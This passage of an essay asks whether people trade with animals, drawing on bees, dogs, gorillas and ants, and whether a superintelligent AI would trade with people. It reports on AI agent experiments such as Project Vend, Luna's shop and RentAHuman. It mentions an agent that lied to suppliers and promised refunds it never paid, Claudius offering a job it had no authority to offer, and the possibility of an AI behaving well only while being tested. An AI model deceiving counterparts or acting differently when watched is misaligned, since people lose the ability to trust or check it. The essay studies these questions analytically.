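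Landgraf's robot does fairly well on this test. It used the bees' own dance, and its followers moved around it much as they would around a live dancer. But its signals were only about food, so it fails on variety. The Yao honey hunters' call fails immediately, because honeyguides don't say "brrr-hmm" to each other. Yet only the call supports a real exchange, which suggests that the test doesn't measure what trade needs.

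A machine that passed the test could still have trouble making an offer. Decoding reveals what animals already tell each other, such as where the food is or who is calling. If dolphins never propose deals to other dolphins, there is no dolphin signal for "if you do this, I'll do that" to decode, and people would have to teach them one. The capuchins that traded metal discs for apple show that people can teach an animal something like this without decoding anything.

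Decoding animals' signals might be more useful for finding out what to offer them. A person who could tell which food an animal was asking for, or whether it wanted to be left alone, would make better offers and notice when the animal refused them.

Better signals could also leave animals worse off. Hunters have long used duck calls to imitate ducks' signals, and they shoot the ducks that respond as if to another duck. The Week mentions the worry that new tools for decoding sound could help poachers, or let people exploit species they have never domesticated. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Earth Species Project, says the point is to understand animals and not really to talk to them. He also notes that people are assuming other species want to talk to us.

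### A wallet for gorillas

Another approach is to appoint someone to make deals for the animal, without communicating with it. In August 2024, an organisation called Tehanu gave a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda a digital identity and a digital wallet. According to *Interspecies money is here*, a Brookings commentary by supporters of the idea, Tehanu acts as the gorillas' trustee. It uses AI to help work out what is good for them, then pays people who live nearby to provide it. Finextra reports that these people are paid after they do the work.

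Tehanu decides what the gorillas want, with help from its software. *Money as Memory* (2025), Tehanu's own description of the pilot, says the payments follow "AI-inferred gorilla interests". Some of these interests are easy to infer, since a gorilla presumably doesn't want poachers around. But the Brookings commentary also lists mobile phones and data-collecting sensors among the services a gorilla might request through its trustee, though a gorilla is very unlikely to want a phone.

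The idea of a trustee is reasonable in itself. A baby who inherits a house can sell it through a guardian, and the sale is real even though the baby doesn't understand it. The payments in Rwanda also involve real trade, between Tehanu and the people it pays, because those people can turn the work down and get money for doing it.

The gorillas didn't earn the money in their wallet. The scheme is conservation funding held in their name, and its supporters want to expand it with money from charities, international institutions and governments that already pay for conservation. They also say that most of the money should end up with people, because a scheme that doesn't work for people won't work for animals.

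The scheme could still be a good way to fund conservation. Paying for finished work is sensible, and people who earn money from gorillas have a reason to want them around. Supporters hope to cover 100 species by 2030, and Tehanu plans to try elephants in India and ancient beech trees in Romania. Beech trees can't accept or refuse an offer, so the scheme doesn't need a partner that can.

For this to be more like trade, the gorillas would need a way to earn money and a way to say no. They arguably earn some already, because tourists pay to see them. According to the Brookings commentary, Tehanu values Rwanda's gorillas at nearly $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the country's annual output. Suppose part of each ticket went into the wallet, and the software detected that the gorillas moved away whenever visitors arrived. A conscientious trustee would have to ask for fewer visitors, and the park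 would lose money. The supporters acknowledge that they still need a good way to choose trustees and safeguards to make sure trustees act responsibly. They would need both before the gorillas' preference could prevail over the park's interest in selling tickets.

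## Would people pay animals, or simply use them?

The most direct objection to Grace's claim about communication is that people could understand animals and still not trade with them. A trustee could understand the gorillas perfectly and still lose a dispute with the park's managers. People already communicate with many animals, including some that understand payment, but instead of trading with them, they mostly own them, breed them and replace the ones that don't do what they want.

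Lassie, the film collie, made millions for other people and got biscuits and pats in return. Pal, the male dog who first played her, followed his trainer's signals well enough to carry a feature film, so poor communication was hardly the reason he wasn't paid. But he couldn't move to another studio, and his trainer could breed more collies. Several of Pal's descendants played the part after him.

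Critics also point to animals that people have no use for. They estimate that keeping a research chimpanzee costs more than $20,000 a year, and it's hard to think of a job that would cover this, especially since the chimpanzee might attack those it works with. People in ancient Mesopotamia crossed Syrian wild asses with donkeys to breed animals that could pull wagons, then switched to horses, and the wild ass is now extinct. It survived for thousands of years after the switch, and hunters seem to have killed the last of them, so the example is a little unfair. But nobody had much reason to keep a herd once horses had replaced the hybrids.

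Owning an animal doesn't give people everything they could gain by trading with it, which answers part of the objection. Suppose a dog keeps eating deer droppings on walks, and this costs its owner $300 a year in vet's bills. The owner would happily spend $100 a year on sausages to make it stop, but can't explain the deal to the dog. If the dog understood and agreed, the owner would be $200 a year better off and the dog would have the sausages.

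If a dog could understand its owner, ownership would affect what the owner said. "Leave that alone and you'll get a sausage" might work, but so might "leave that alone or you're staying on the lead", which is cheaper. Getting dogs to leave things alone is a more serious problem in New Zealand, where they kill kiwis. Trainers there use electric collars rather than food to teach dogs to avoid the birds.

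Many owners look after pets at a loss. They pay for operations on elderly cats, and a few spend tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead dog. This is good evidence that people can care about animals that are no use to them. But it isn't trade, any more than feeding a baby is, and the pet has no way to negotiate better treatment if its owner loses interest.

### Did wolves get a good deal?

Dogs might be the result of an old bargain between wolves and people. The wolves would have got food and safety, and the people would have got warnings of danger or help with hunting. Researchers disagree about how domestication began, so it is unclear whether the wolves had any choice.

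In the scavenging account, wolves came to human camps for scraps. The less fearful ones ate better and had more pups, and their descendants became dogs. These wolves could leave whenever they liked, as honeyguides can. In the adoption account, people took wolf pups and raised them by hand, and probably killed the ones that didn't become tame. That would be coerced use from the start, even if the surviving pups were well fed.

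Both accounts have problems. *A new future for dog breeding* notes that people at the time probably didn't leave enough food to support a population of wolves, and probably wouldn't have tolerated unsocialised wolves so close to home. Against the adoption account, *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) says that archaeologists have found little evidence of pets from the period, that people would have needed spare food, and that it's unclear what they gained from raising wolves.

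Elzinga and colleagues tested another objection to the scavenging account, that there wasn't enough time for it. They simulated a wolf population over 15,000 years, giving each animal a score from 0 to 1 for how well it tolerated people. Tolerant wolves were better at getting scraps from people, wary ones were better at getting wild food, and any that got neither starved. The researchers then checked whether the population split into a tolerant group and a wary one, and concluded that lack of time doesn't rule the account out. But they had to choose how much of the food came from people, and the model contains no people who might kill a wolf, so it can't be used to answer the other two objections.

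*Companion animals support human wellbeing and health* describes adoption as now the mainstream view, and argues that scavenging would have made wolves used to people without socialising them. People may also have kept wolves long after dogs existed. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* reports on the remains of two wolves, between 3,000 and 5,000 years old, from a human site on an isolated Baltic island. The wolves were small and had eaten a lot of seafood, which fits with people having kept them, though other explanations are possible.

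The oldest dogs that geneticists have identified don't settle how domestication began, but they suggest that groups of hunter-gatherers passed dogs on to each other. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identifies a dog from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye that is about 15,800 years old and one from a British cave that is about 14,300 years old. The two dogs were genetically very similar, although the people they lived with were not. The paper suggests that the dogs may have been passed on as one culture spread across Europe. Nobody knows whether people swapped the dogs, gave them away or stole them, but if they did trade them, the dogs were goods rather than trading partners.

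Laurent Frantz, one of the study's leaders, suggests in SNSB's *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered* that the dogs were useful as an alarm system. But dogs bark at strangers without any agreement, so people only had to keep them around to get this service.

LMU Munich's *World's oldest genetic evidence for domestic dogs identified in Europe and Türkiye* says that people at Pınarbaşı probably fed their dogs fish and buried them on purpose. Marsh and colleagues also mention an animal buried with two people in Germany about 14,300 years ago. It had survived an illness that would have killed it without long nursing. It can't have been much use as an alarm while it was that ill, so people seem to have kept pets for a very long time even when they got less from them than they gave.

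Dogs have done well in numbers. *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health* estimates that there are about 200,000 wild wolves and more than a billion dogs, of which around 470 million are pets. But chickens are even more numerous, and few people would say battery hens are well paid, so a species can multiply under an arrangement that most of its members would refuse.

### Who gets the bee's wages?

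Honeybees are a good test of whether people would pay animals, because their work already has a market price. Economists used to think pollination had no price, and in 1952 James Meade used apples and bees as an example of a missing market, in which orchards feed the bees, bees pollinate the orchards, and nobody pays for either.

*The Fable of the Bees* (Cheung, 1973) examined how growers and beekeepers actually dealt with each other, using data from only eight beekeepers, all in Washington state. The BBC's *What can bees teach economists about how markets work?* explains that apple farmers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination, while beekeepers paid farmers of some other crops, such as mint, for nectar. *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits* (Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, 2012) reached similar conclusions with a much larger survey.

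Rucker and colleagues use the term "bee wage". In their model, the wage equals the value of the honey and fruit that one more hive adds. The beekeeper collects all of it. Suppose the going wage is $200 a hive. If the bees make $40 worth of honey in an orchard, the beekeeper keeps the honey and the grower pays the other $160. If they make $210 worth in a field of mint, the beekeeper can pay the farmer $10 and still earn $200.

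Pollination contracts can be quite detailed. According to SARE's *Pollination for Hire*, a broker or grower inspects some of the hives, and almond growers may pay by the average number of frames of bees in each. University of Illinois' *Honey bees in demand* describes a survey in which beekeepers choosing between contracts most valued a clause that protected their hives from pesticides. The bees would presumably want that protection too. An owner's interests can match an animal's, since a beekeeper can't earn pollination fees from a dead hive.

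The money is less evenly shared. USDA's *Honey* (2026), the US agriculture department's annual report on beekeeping, gives these figures for 2025:

| What the bees brought in | $ million | What beekeepers spent on them | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 353 | Syrup and other feed | 55 |
| Pollination fees | 225 | Treating mites and other problems | 28 |
| Queens, wax and other sales | 48 | Hives and their fittings | 18 |

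So for every dollar the bees brought in, beekeepers spent about 9 cents on feeding them and 16 cents on all three kinds of upkeep together. The rest isn't all profit, because beekeepers also pay for trucks, fuel and labour. The bees also eat some of their own honey. But beekeepers base their spending on what it takes to keep the hives working, not on what the bees' work is worth.

A beekeeper can also do a lot to bees without their agreement. Smoke calms them while the beekeeper opens the hive, and syrup can replace the honey the beekeeper takes. Rucker and colleagues describe trucks that carry 400 to 500 hives each, travelling under nets at night because bees fly only by day. Almonds alone need over two million hives, about 99% of all US colonies in January 2024, according to a later article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine.

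The trip helps colonies grow because it takes the bees from midwinter to something like late spring, according to Oregon State University Extension. But it also brings together bees from all over the country. In Indiana Public Media's *Local beekeeper says the bees are alright following historic die off* (2026), the beekeeper Joe May says that every year the almond bees bring back whatever pests and diseases they have.

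*Preliminary Results from the 2025-2026 US Beekeeping Survey* (Giacobino, Steinhauer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American beekeepers lost 39.9% of their colonies in the year to April 2026, slightly below the 15-year average of 42.3%. Auburn University (2026) reports losses of about 55% in each of the previous two years, both records at the time. Beekeepers in the survey said that losing 21.1% over the winter would be acceptable, a death rate few employers would accept among their staff.

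We can't tell from a colony's death how its bees felt while they were alive, and wild colonies die too. But prices help explain why beekeepers can absorb these losses. In 2025, a new queen cost $22 and a small starter colony cost $130, while Choices puts the average almond fee at $188 a hive between 2022 and 2024, so one almond season more than covered a replacement. May says a good beekeeper who loses half the hives can be back to the old number in six months, whereas a cattle farmer with similar losses would need years. Choices' *Honey Bee Mortality, Markets, and the Food Supply* also finds that commercial beekeepers replace dead hives quickly and fairly cheaply. However, Giacobino and colleagues note that the number of colonies in 2025 was the lowest since 2008, so beekeepers may be struggling to keep up.

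Unlike an ox in a yoke, bees can fly away. A whole colony sometimes abandons its hive, often because of hunger, pests or too much disturbance. Beekeepers call this absconding, and the risk of it gives them a reason to keep the bees fed and reasonably undisturbed. This is the part of beekeeping that most resembles trade. But a colony that leaves loses its comb, stored food and young. Some beekeepers also make leaving harder, without improving the hive, by clipping the queen's wings so that she can't fly off with a swarm.

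### What can force get?

An owner doesn't always have to pay for an animal's service, even though, as Grace rightly says, nobody can seize a service before the animal performs it. Bees pollinate plants while gathering their own food, so a bee that refused to do it would go hungry. An ox is easy to force to work, because anyone can see when the plough has stopped, and a jab with a stick gets the ox moving again. Honey, milk and wool are even easier to take without payment, because the owner can collect them once the animal has made them.

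Force works much less well when a task needs care and nobody can check the result. A frightened rat in a minefield mostly wants to get away from its handler, and the handler can't tell a lazy search from a thorough one until a missed mine explodes. That is a good reason to reward the rat with banana instead. But the reward only has to keep the rat searching, however much the cleared field is worth, because the rat can't go to work for another charity.

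Many of the jobs Grace suggests for ants need this kind of care. If ants were checking inside a wall for smoke, nobody could see whether they had actually looked, and threatening them would mostly teach them to report that everything was fine. So her argument is strongest for work that people can't watch, and weaker for jobs like cleaning the cafeteria floor, where anyone can see whether crumbs are left.

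### Breeding a cheaper worker

If people won't work for the wage an employer offers, the employer has to raise it, improve the job or find somebody else, but an employer who breeds animals can also breed workers that want less.

People may be able to pay dogs with affection. *Deference or sociability?* reviews evidence that domestication made dogs less afraid of people and keener on their company. One genetic variant associated with friendlier behaviour is much more common in dogs than in wolves, and researchers link it to Williams-Beuren syndrome, a condition that makes people unusually sociable. Other researchers have criticised the design of these studies. But if the result holds up, a pat on the head is worth more to a dog than to a wolf, and it costs the owner nothing.

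Beekeepers can do this even faster. If a colony is bad-tempered, the beekeeper can kill its queen and put in one from a gentler line for about $22. Workers live only a few weeks in summer, so within about two months the new queen's daughters have replaced nearly all of them.

Breeding is imprecise because it changes traits the breeder didn't select for. *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* describes a long experiment in which researchers bred foxes for low aggression, and the foxes also developed other traits common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and shorter snouts. Breeding is also slow for animals that take years to grow up. For faster-maturing animals such as dogs and bees, though, it limits how much bargaining would achieve, because people could breed replacements that didn't ask for payment.

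### "Leave or we'll kill you"

Grace's minimal bargain with the ants could include sparing their lives if they leave the house. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what we compare it with. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in the expected course of events, and an offer makes them better off. "Expected" can mean what would usually happen or what ought to happen. Households usually poison ants, so the bargain is an offer by the first standard, but it's a threat by the second if the household has no right to poison them.

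A homeowner might say that making ants leave the kitchen is neither paying nor using them, just a remedy for trespass. People can tell a stranger in their kitchen to leave without owing them anything, but they normally can't kill the stranger for eating their crumbs. Trespass therefore justifies telling the ants to leave much better than it justifies threatening to kill them. The ants may also have been there first. If a builder wants an empty lot where a colony has lived for years, the builder is the intruder, and paying the ants to move seems much more reasonable.

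Now suppose the ants could talk. A box of bait costs $6, and they offer to leave for $1 worth of honey. Accepting would save the household $5 and spare the ants, but the household might still refuse. If the ants believe it would rather spend $6 on bait than pay them anything, they will leave for nothing, so the household gains from seeming stubborn. The ants could try being stubborn too, but they would be risking their lives, and the household only $5.

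Honey might also attract more colonies, and paying seven of them $1 each would cost more than the bait. Many people would refuse on principle as well. They might feel that ants able to negotiate should know to stay out of the kitchen, and that asking for payment to leave is extortion.

People do make deals like this with each other, though. American landlords often pay tenants to move out, an arrangement called "cash for keys", because taking them to court would cost more and take longer. Tenants can ask for this money because the law makes landlords go to court to evict them. If a landlord could legally poison a tenant for $6, the landlord would have no financial reason to pay more than that.

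### Hume's gentle usage

In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures in much the same position as those ants. They live among people and are rational, but are too weak to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac quotes Hume's conclusion that "we should be bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage" to them. But Hume thought justice would not bind us, and that such creatures would keep their possessions only by our permission.

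The creatures Hume imagines are rational, so they could presumably talk. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that they can obey, give up their belongings and resent their status, but they have no part in the conventions that create rights. This is a serious problem for Grace's argument, because talking ants could offer to clean a floor for $5 and people could agree, but if people then refused to pay, Hume would call it unkind rather than unjust.

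Zagorac understandably calls the passage controversial. A newborn baby can't make anyone feel its resentment either, but most people think it has rights. Hume may have been explaining how rules of property arise rather than recommending that we ignore the weak. He also wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves this far above the native peoples they conquered, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. So powerful people may be bad judges of who fits his description.

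Communication could give animals some power as well as a way to make offers, but only if they can work out what people value and agree among themselves to target it. An ant colony that knew who had threatened it, and cared, could do a lot of damage to the wiring inside a wall. People already pay the macaques at Uluwatu partly because the monkeys can destroy a stolen phone.

### Wages, land and consent

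Some recent philosophers think justice protects animals however weak they are. Alasdair Cochrane argues that animals have rights not to suffer and not to be killed, but that most of them have no interest in freedom for its own sake. He thinks people may sometimes put animals to work, but that working animals should have labour rights, such as rest, safe conditions and retirement. *Animal Labour*, a 2020 collection edited by Charlotte Blattner, Kendra Coulter and Will Kymlicka, asks when work could be good for animals as well as for the people who use them. In it, Blattner argues for banning forced labour and letting animals choose their work.

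John Hadley proposes giving wild animals a property right in the territory they need, with a human guardian to negotiate with anyone who wants to change it. He wasn't writing about kitchen ants, but the same right could matter a lot to the ants on the builder's empty lot. Suppose the lot is worth $10,000 more to the builder than the next best site. The ants can't ask for more than $6 if the builder can poison them for that amount. If they own the lot, their guardian can ask for up to $10,000, even if the ants don't understand the negotiation.

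Consent is harder to fix this way, because an animal that doesn't understand a contract can't agree to one. Defenders of animal labour reply that animals can still refuse. A dog that backs away from its harness every morning is fairly clearly refusing to work, and its handler could treat that as final. But the handler usually also controls the dog's food and home, so the dog may not feel free to refuse. Enthusiasm is hard to interpret too, because people bred sheepdogs to love herding.

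The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that better working conditions wouldn't be enough, because as long as animals are property, their owners' interests will come before their own. He wants people to stop breeding domestic animals.

A shared language would solve only part of the consent problem. A dog could tell us that it wanted the job and complain if it changed its mind, but a four-year-old child can do that too, and we don't let four-year-olds sign employment contracts. We might well decide that talking dogs needed guardians to protect them from people who would offer a small treat for a year's work.

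### What would talking change?

Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used language to give detailed orders, make threats and sometimes make offers. Where the work needed skill or care, some owners paid bonuses or let people hire themselves out and keep part of what they earned, and some of those people bought their freedom. In the fields, where an overseer could watch the work, owners relied much more on the whip. So communication can lead owners to pay even people with almost no rights, but mainly where force works badly.

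A shared language could make animals' work more valuable, but who gained would depend partly on whether the animals were free to leave. Training a dog to smell cancer costs about $24,000 in a trainer's time if half the dogs fail. Suppose explaining the job to the dog cut this to $4,000. If the dog had an owner, the owner could keep the $20,000 saved and give the dog no more than before. A dog that was free to leave could ask for more, because it could refuse the job or offer to work at another hospital. If thousands of other dogs had equally good noses, it would still get far less than $20,000, but the hospital would have to offer it something better than its other options.

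Animals would gain most from talking where their owners already had a reason to listen. A bee colony that could report mites early would save its beekeeper the cost of replacing it, and a dog could tell the vet where it hurt. If pigs could beg for their lives, some people would probably no longer want to eat pork. But pleading might not be enough to protect them, since many slave owners sold people who had begged not to be separated from their children.

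## Are people to advanced AI what ants are to people?

Grace finds two differences between the ants' position and ours, one favorable to trade and one unfavorable. AI can talk to us, which should make trade easier than it is with ants. But ants can do many things that people can't, and at some point people may have no skill that AI lacks.

Grace even wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. A person who eats the equivalent of half a kilogram of sugar a day costs about as much to feed as 250,000 ants, at the 2 milligrams a day she assumes for each ant. The person is more useful at nearly everything, but ants can work inside pipes that are too small for people. An AI without tiny robots might still want ants for that work after it no longer needed human plumbers.

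For people to be in the position ants are in now, AI would have to be willing to pay us generously for things we do better than it does, but unable to tell us so or even warn us to get out of the way. Hardly anyone worries about that, and the usual worry is about an AI that could easily offer us a trade but has no reason to.

Grace thinks that point may be some way off. AI will probably learn to do everything people do, but it might become very powerful while people are still useful for some niche tasks. For example, an AI might be able to break into any computer before it could cheaply replace the people who mend power lines. It would then have a reason to keep those people working, though not necessarily to pay them well. This period would end once robots were good enough, and nobody knows how long that would take.

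Grace has another reply to the objection that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless. She points out that ants are useless to us only by "an accident of signaling systems", which can't happen between AI and people, so perhaps we shouldn't expect to become useless so easily. But people could still lose their work to something cheaper, even though they can talk to AI.

### Too fast to bother with us?

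If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would have time for about a week's worth of human thought while someone took a minute to consider its offer. Some critics of Grace's argument expect a speed gap like this to be a barrier to communication in itself.

But waiting for an answer wastes time only if there is nothing else to do. A shop that orders goods from overseas may wait a month for the ship, and it sells other things in the meantime. Software can wait even more easily, because it can work on another problem or shut down until the answer comes. A superintelligence could also leave conversations with people to a smaller, cheaper model, as chief executives leave the phones to their staff. Managing the cafeteria ants was expensive because a human manager's time costs far more than the ants do.

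People's slowness matters more when other work has to wait for them. If an AI can design a machine in an hour and people take three days to bolt it together, the AI has a strong reason to find a faster way to assemble it. That could reduce what people earn, but the AI could still talk to them.

People might also lack the concepts needed to negotiate with a superintelligence. Grace replies that a simple bargain needs very few. It would be useful to tell ants "Go over there and we won't kill you", for example, and that isn't a profound idea. Workers also don't need to know what a job is for. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an online listing that offered €9 to someone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, even though the listing didn't explain why.

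Understanding matters more when people have to judge whether a deal is good for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment at the company, which makes the Claude models. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Models then haggled for them in ordinary English, without asking for their approval. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

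Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model. Across all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38.

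The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with the stronger one and 11 with the weaker one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

So people can make a deal with something smarter than their own representative, gain less from it than the other side does, and still think it was fair. But they can refuse a deal that would leave them worse off. A seller who knows that a bike is worth $30 to her has no reason to take less than $30, however clever the buyer is. The danger is that a superintelligence could be persuasive enough to change her mind about what the bike is worth.

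### Whose money is it?

AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a web browser, already buy things and hire people. Consumer agents shop with their users' money, so the seller is trading with the user, not the agent. Experiments in which an agent runs a business are more interesting, because the agent makes more of the decisions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran vending machines in the company's offices. Its original instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it that it owned the machine and had to "generate profits". At first it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, it made money in most weeks, but it still had to ask a person before buying anything. When an employee reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security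 officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone.

Andon Labs, the startup that worked with Anthropic on the vending machines, then gave an AI agent a shop to run. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the startup signed a lease in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to the agent, Luna, which runs on Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, the remaining $38,000 would pay for about five more months of rent.

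Luna is a lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff, and told workers not to worry when they were late. It eventually recommended firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. People reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

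The founders say they want to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. Either way, Fortune (2026) reports that the startup, Andon Labs, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they are trading with Andon Labs, and Luna is more like a manager than an employer.

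Of these agents, one in Project Deal came closest to buying something for itself. An employee told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. It was still following her instructions and spending her budget. Anthropic keeps the balls in the office on Claude's behalf.

### Humans for rent

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. If language were the only barrier between agents and human workers, the site should be busy. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

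Work is much harder to find there. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings visible on 20 February, which offered 12,049 places at a median of $25 per worker. The site reported 539,000 registered workers at the time, or about 45 for every place, and posters had filled under 3% of the places. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes a Wired reporter who offered himself at $20 an hour, instead of the default $50, and got no messages.

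Most of the employers also seem to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May. The site labelled 676 of the posters as human, 72 as agents or bots, and 31 as "other". These labels aren't very reliable. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, but the site labelled nearly every poster as human. People can use those channels too, so these listings don't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone.

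The founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) adds that the agents usually work for a company or a developer. In one job, an artist who wanted to try the website paid somebody in Budapest $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

Low demand on RentAHuman shows that a shared language and a crowd of willing workers aren't enough to create much trade. Somebody also has to want the work done and be able to pay for it. The low demand doesn't show that AI has little use for people, because the site is new and some posters don't pay.

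The listings suggest what people's niche uses might be. About half required someone to do something in the physical world, and 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity. In the February listings, some posters wanted people to open accounts in bulk, which is often a step towards fraud. These posters were paying more for a real person's name than for a skill. AI could become better than people at every task and still need a person's name, as long as banks and websites insisted on one. But that demand depends on human rules, and an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules wouldn't need to pay for a name.

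### One saboteur in a hundred

Talking to people doesn't make them trustworthy. Critics of Grace's argument suggest that if even 1% of people would sabotage an AI that hired them, hiring anyone might not be worthwhile.

Whether that is right depends on how much damage a saboteur could do. Suppose each honest worker leaves the AI $30 better off after wages. If it hires 100 people and one is a saboteur, the other 99 bring in $2,970, so hiring is worthwhile as long as the saboteur does less damage than that. Someone holding a sign in Budapest would struggle to do that much, but someone with the keys to a data centre could do it in a minute.

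The AI could also check people before hiring them. If a $10 check caught nine saboteurs in ten, only about one in a thousand of those hired would be a saboteur. The AI would then gain $20 per honest worker instead of $30, but it would still come out ahead if each saboteur who got through did nearly $20,000 of damage. So a few saboteurs would mostly keep people out of jobs near the machines that the AI depended on, rather than make everyone useless. Those might be some of the best-paid jobs left.

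The number of saboteurs would also depend on the offer. Few people would want revenge on an AI that paid them $70 to hold a sign. Many more would want revenge if the AI told them to leave their homes or die, even if leaving was clearly the better choice. Grace's example of telling ants to go away or be killed works partly because ants presumably wouldn't take the threat as an insult.

In Bali, people give macaques food because the macaques can damage their phones. But an employer is less likely to hire a worker who might damage things, because turning the worker away prevents the damage. If people could smash an advanced AI's robots without working for it, refusing to employ them wouldn't make the robots any safer, and paying them might give them a reason to leave the robots alone.

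### Why would people believe the AI?

An ant cannot tell whether the syrup in a vineyard is food or poison. People would understand an AI's promise much better than an ant understands the syrup, but they might be no better at telling whether the AI would keep it.

Current AI agents don't have a good record. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss* reports that in an earlier vending machine simulation, an agent promised customers refunds that it never paid, and lied to suppliers about their competitors' prices to get better terms. Luna offered to send a worker an advance on her wages through Venmo, a payment app, although it had no Venmo account. That was probably a mistake rather than a lie, but the worker couldn't have relied on the money either way.

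People mostly deal with this by relying on someone other than the agent. Andon Labs guarantees the wages of Luna's staff. RentAHuman holds a poster's payment in escrow until the poster approves the work. Escrow doesn't help someone who does the work before the poster has formally accepted them. One of the two researchers who studied the February listings followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

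Escrow and employment law are modest versions of Hobbes's common power to enforce agreements. They stop working if one side is stronger than the courts. People could still do small jobs for a superintelligence if it paid in advance, because they wouldn't have to trust it. But payment in advance wouldn't be possible if people helped an AI now in return for being left alone once it was powerful. The AI would get their help first, and by the time it had to keep its side of the deal, nobody could force it to.

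People can check an AI in a way they can't check each other, by running copies of the same model thousands of times and counting how often it keeps its promises. That would be good evidence about a simple agent, but a cleverer one might recognise the test and keep its word only while people were checking.

### Bees, dogs or horses?

Ants suit the argument that AI would ignore us, because most people hardly think about ants. "We don't trade with bees" would be a much weaker reply, because people depend on bees and look after them, though people keep nearly all the money. If AI still needed human work but had all the power, beekeeping would be a better guide than ants. That isn't very comforting, since beekeepers can replace the hives that die.

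Dogs are a better comparison than ants if AI becomes fond of people. AI learns from so much human writing that it might come to value human company, or things made by real people. But an AI that liked only some human traits might breed us for those, as people bred wolves into dogs.

Communication was not enough to keep horses in work. A driver could tell a horse to start, stop, turn and speed up, and for centuries the horse's work was worth more than its feed. Then engines replaced most working horses in rich countries within a few decades, although horses understood their drivers as well as ever. Grace's second difference could mean the same for people, depending on how much their work was worth compared with their upkeep.

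These comparisons can disprove a general rule. For example, almond growers are vastly more powerful than bees and still need them, so a large gap in power doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless. But we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI is to treat us like bees rather than ants. The weaker side includes thousands of animal species, but the stronger side is always humans, and AI may not share our preferences.

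The animals also had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people build AI systems, train them and write their instructions. In 2026, people also still own the bank accounts. If wolves could have chosen what people wanted before people learned to breed them, dogs might have got a much better deal.

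## Would people stay worth paying once AI did everything better?

Horses lost their work when engines got better at it, and many people expect the same to happen to human workers. Economists usually reply that someone who is worse at everything can still have something to sell. This reply depends on the difference between absolute and comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage in making something if it uses fewer resources than the other party would, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods.

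Take two imaginary countries that both eat hotdogs in buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But it gives up 2.25 buns for every hotdog it makes, because it could have spent that time making buns. Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs.

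Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If they plan to trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns in 45. Freedonia then gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and both have what they wanted. Freedonia saves an hour by trading with a country that is worse at everything, and Sylvania saves five.

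The economist David Ricardo published this idea, known as comparative advantage, in 1817, and the arithmetic is correct. Even if AI becomes better at everything, it doesn't follow that people will have nothing to offer. But the hotdog example leaves out people's need to eat.

### A job that doesn't pay for lunch

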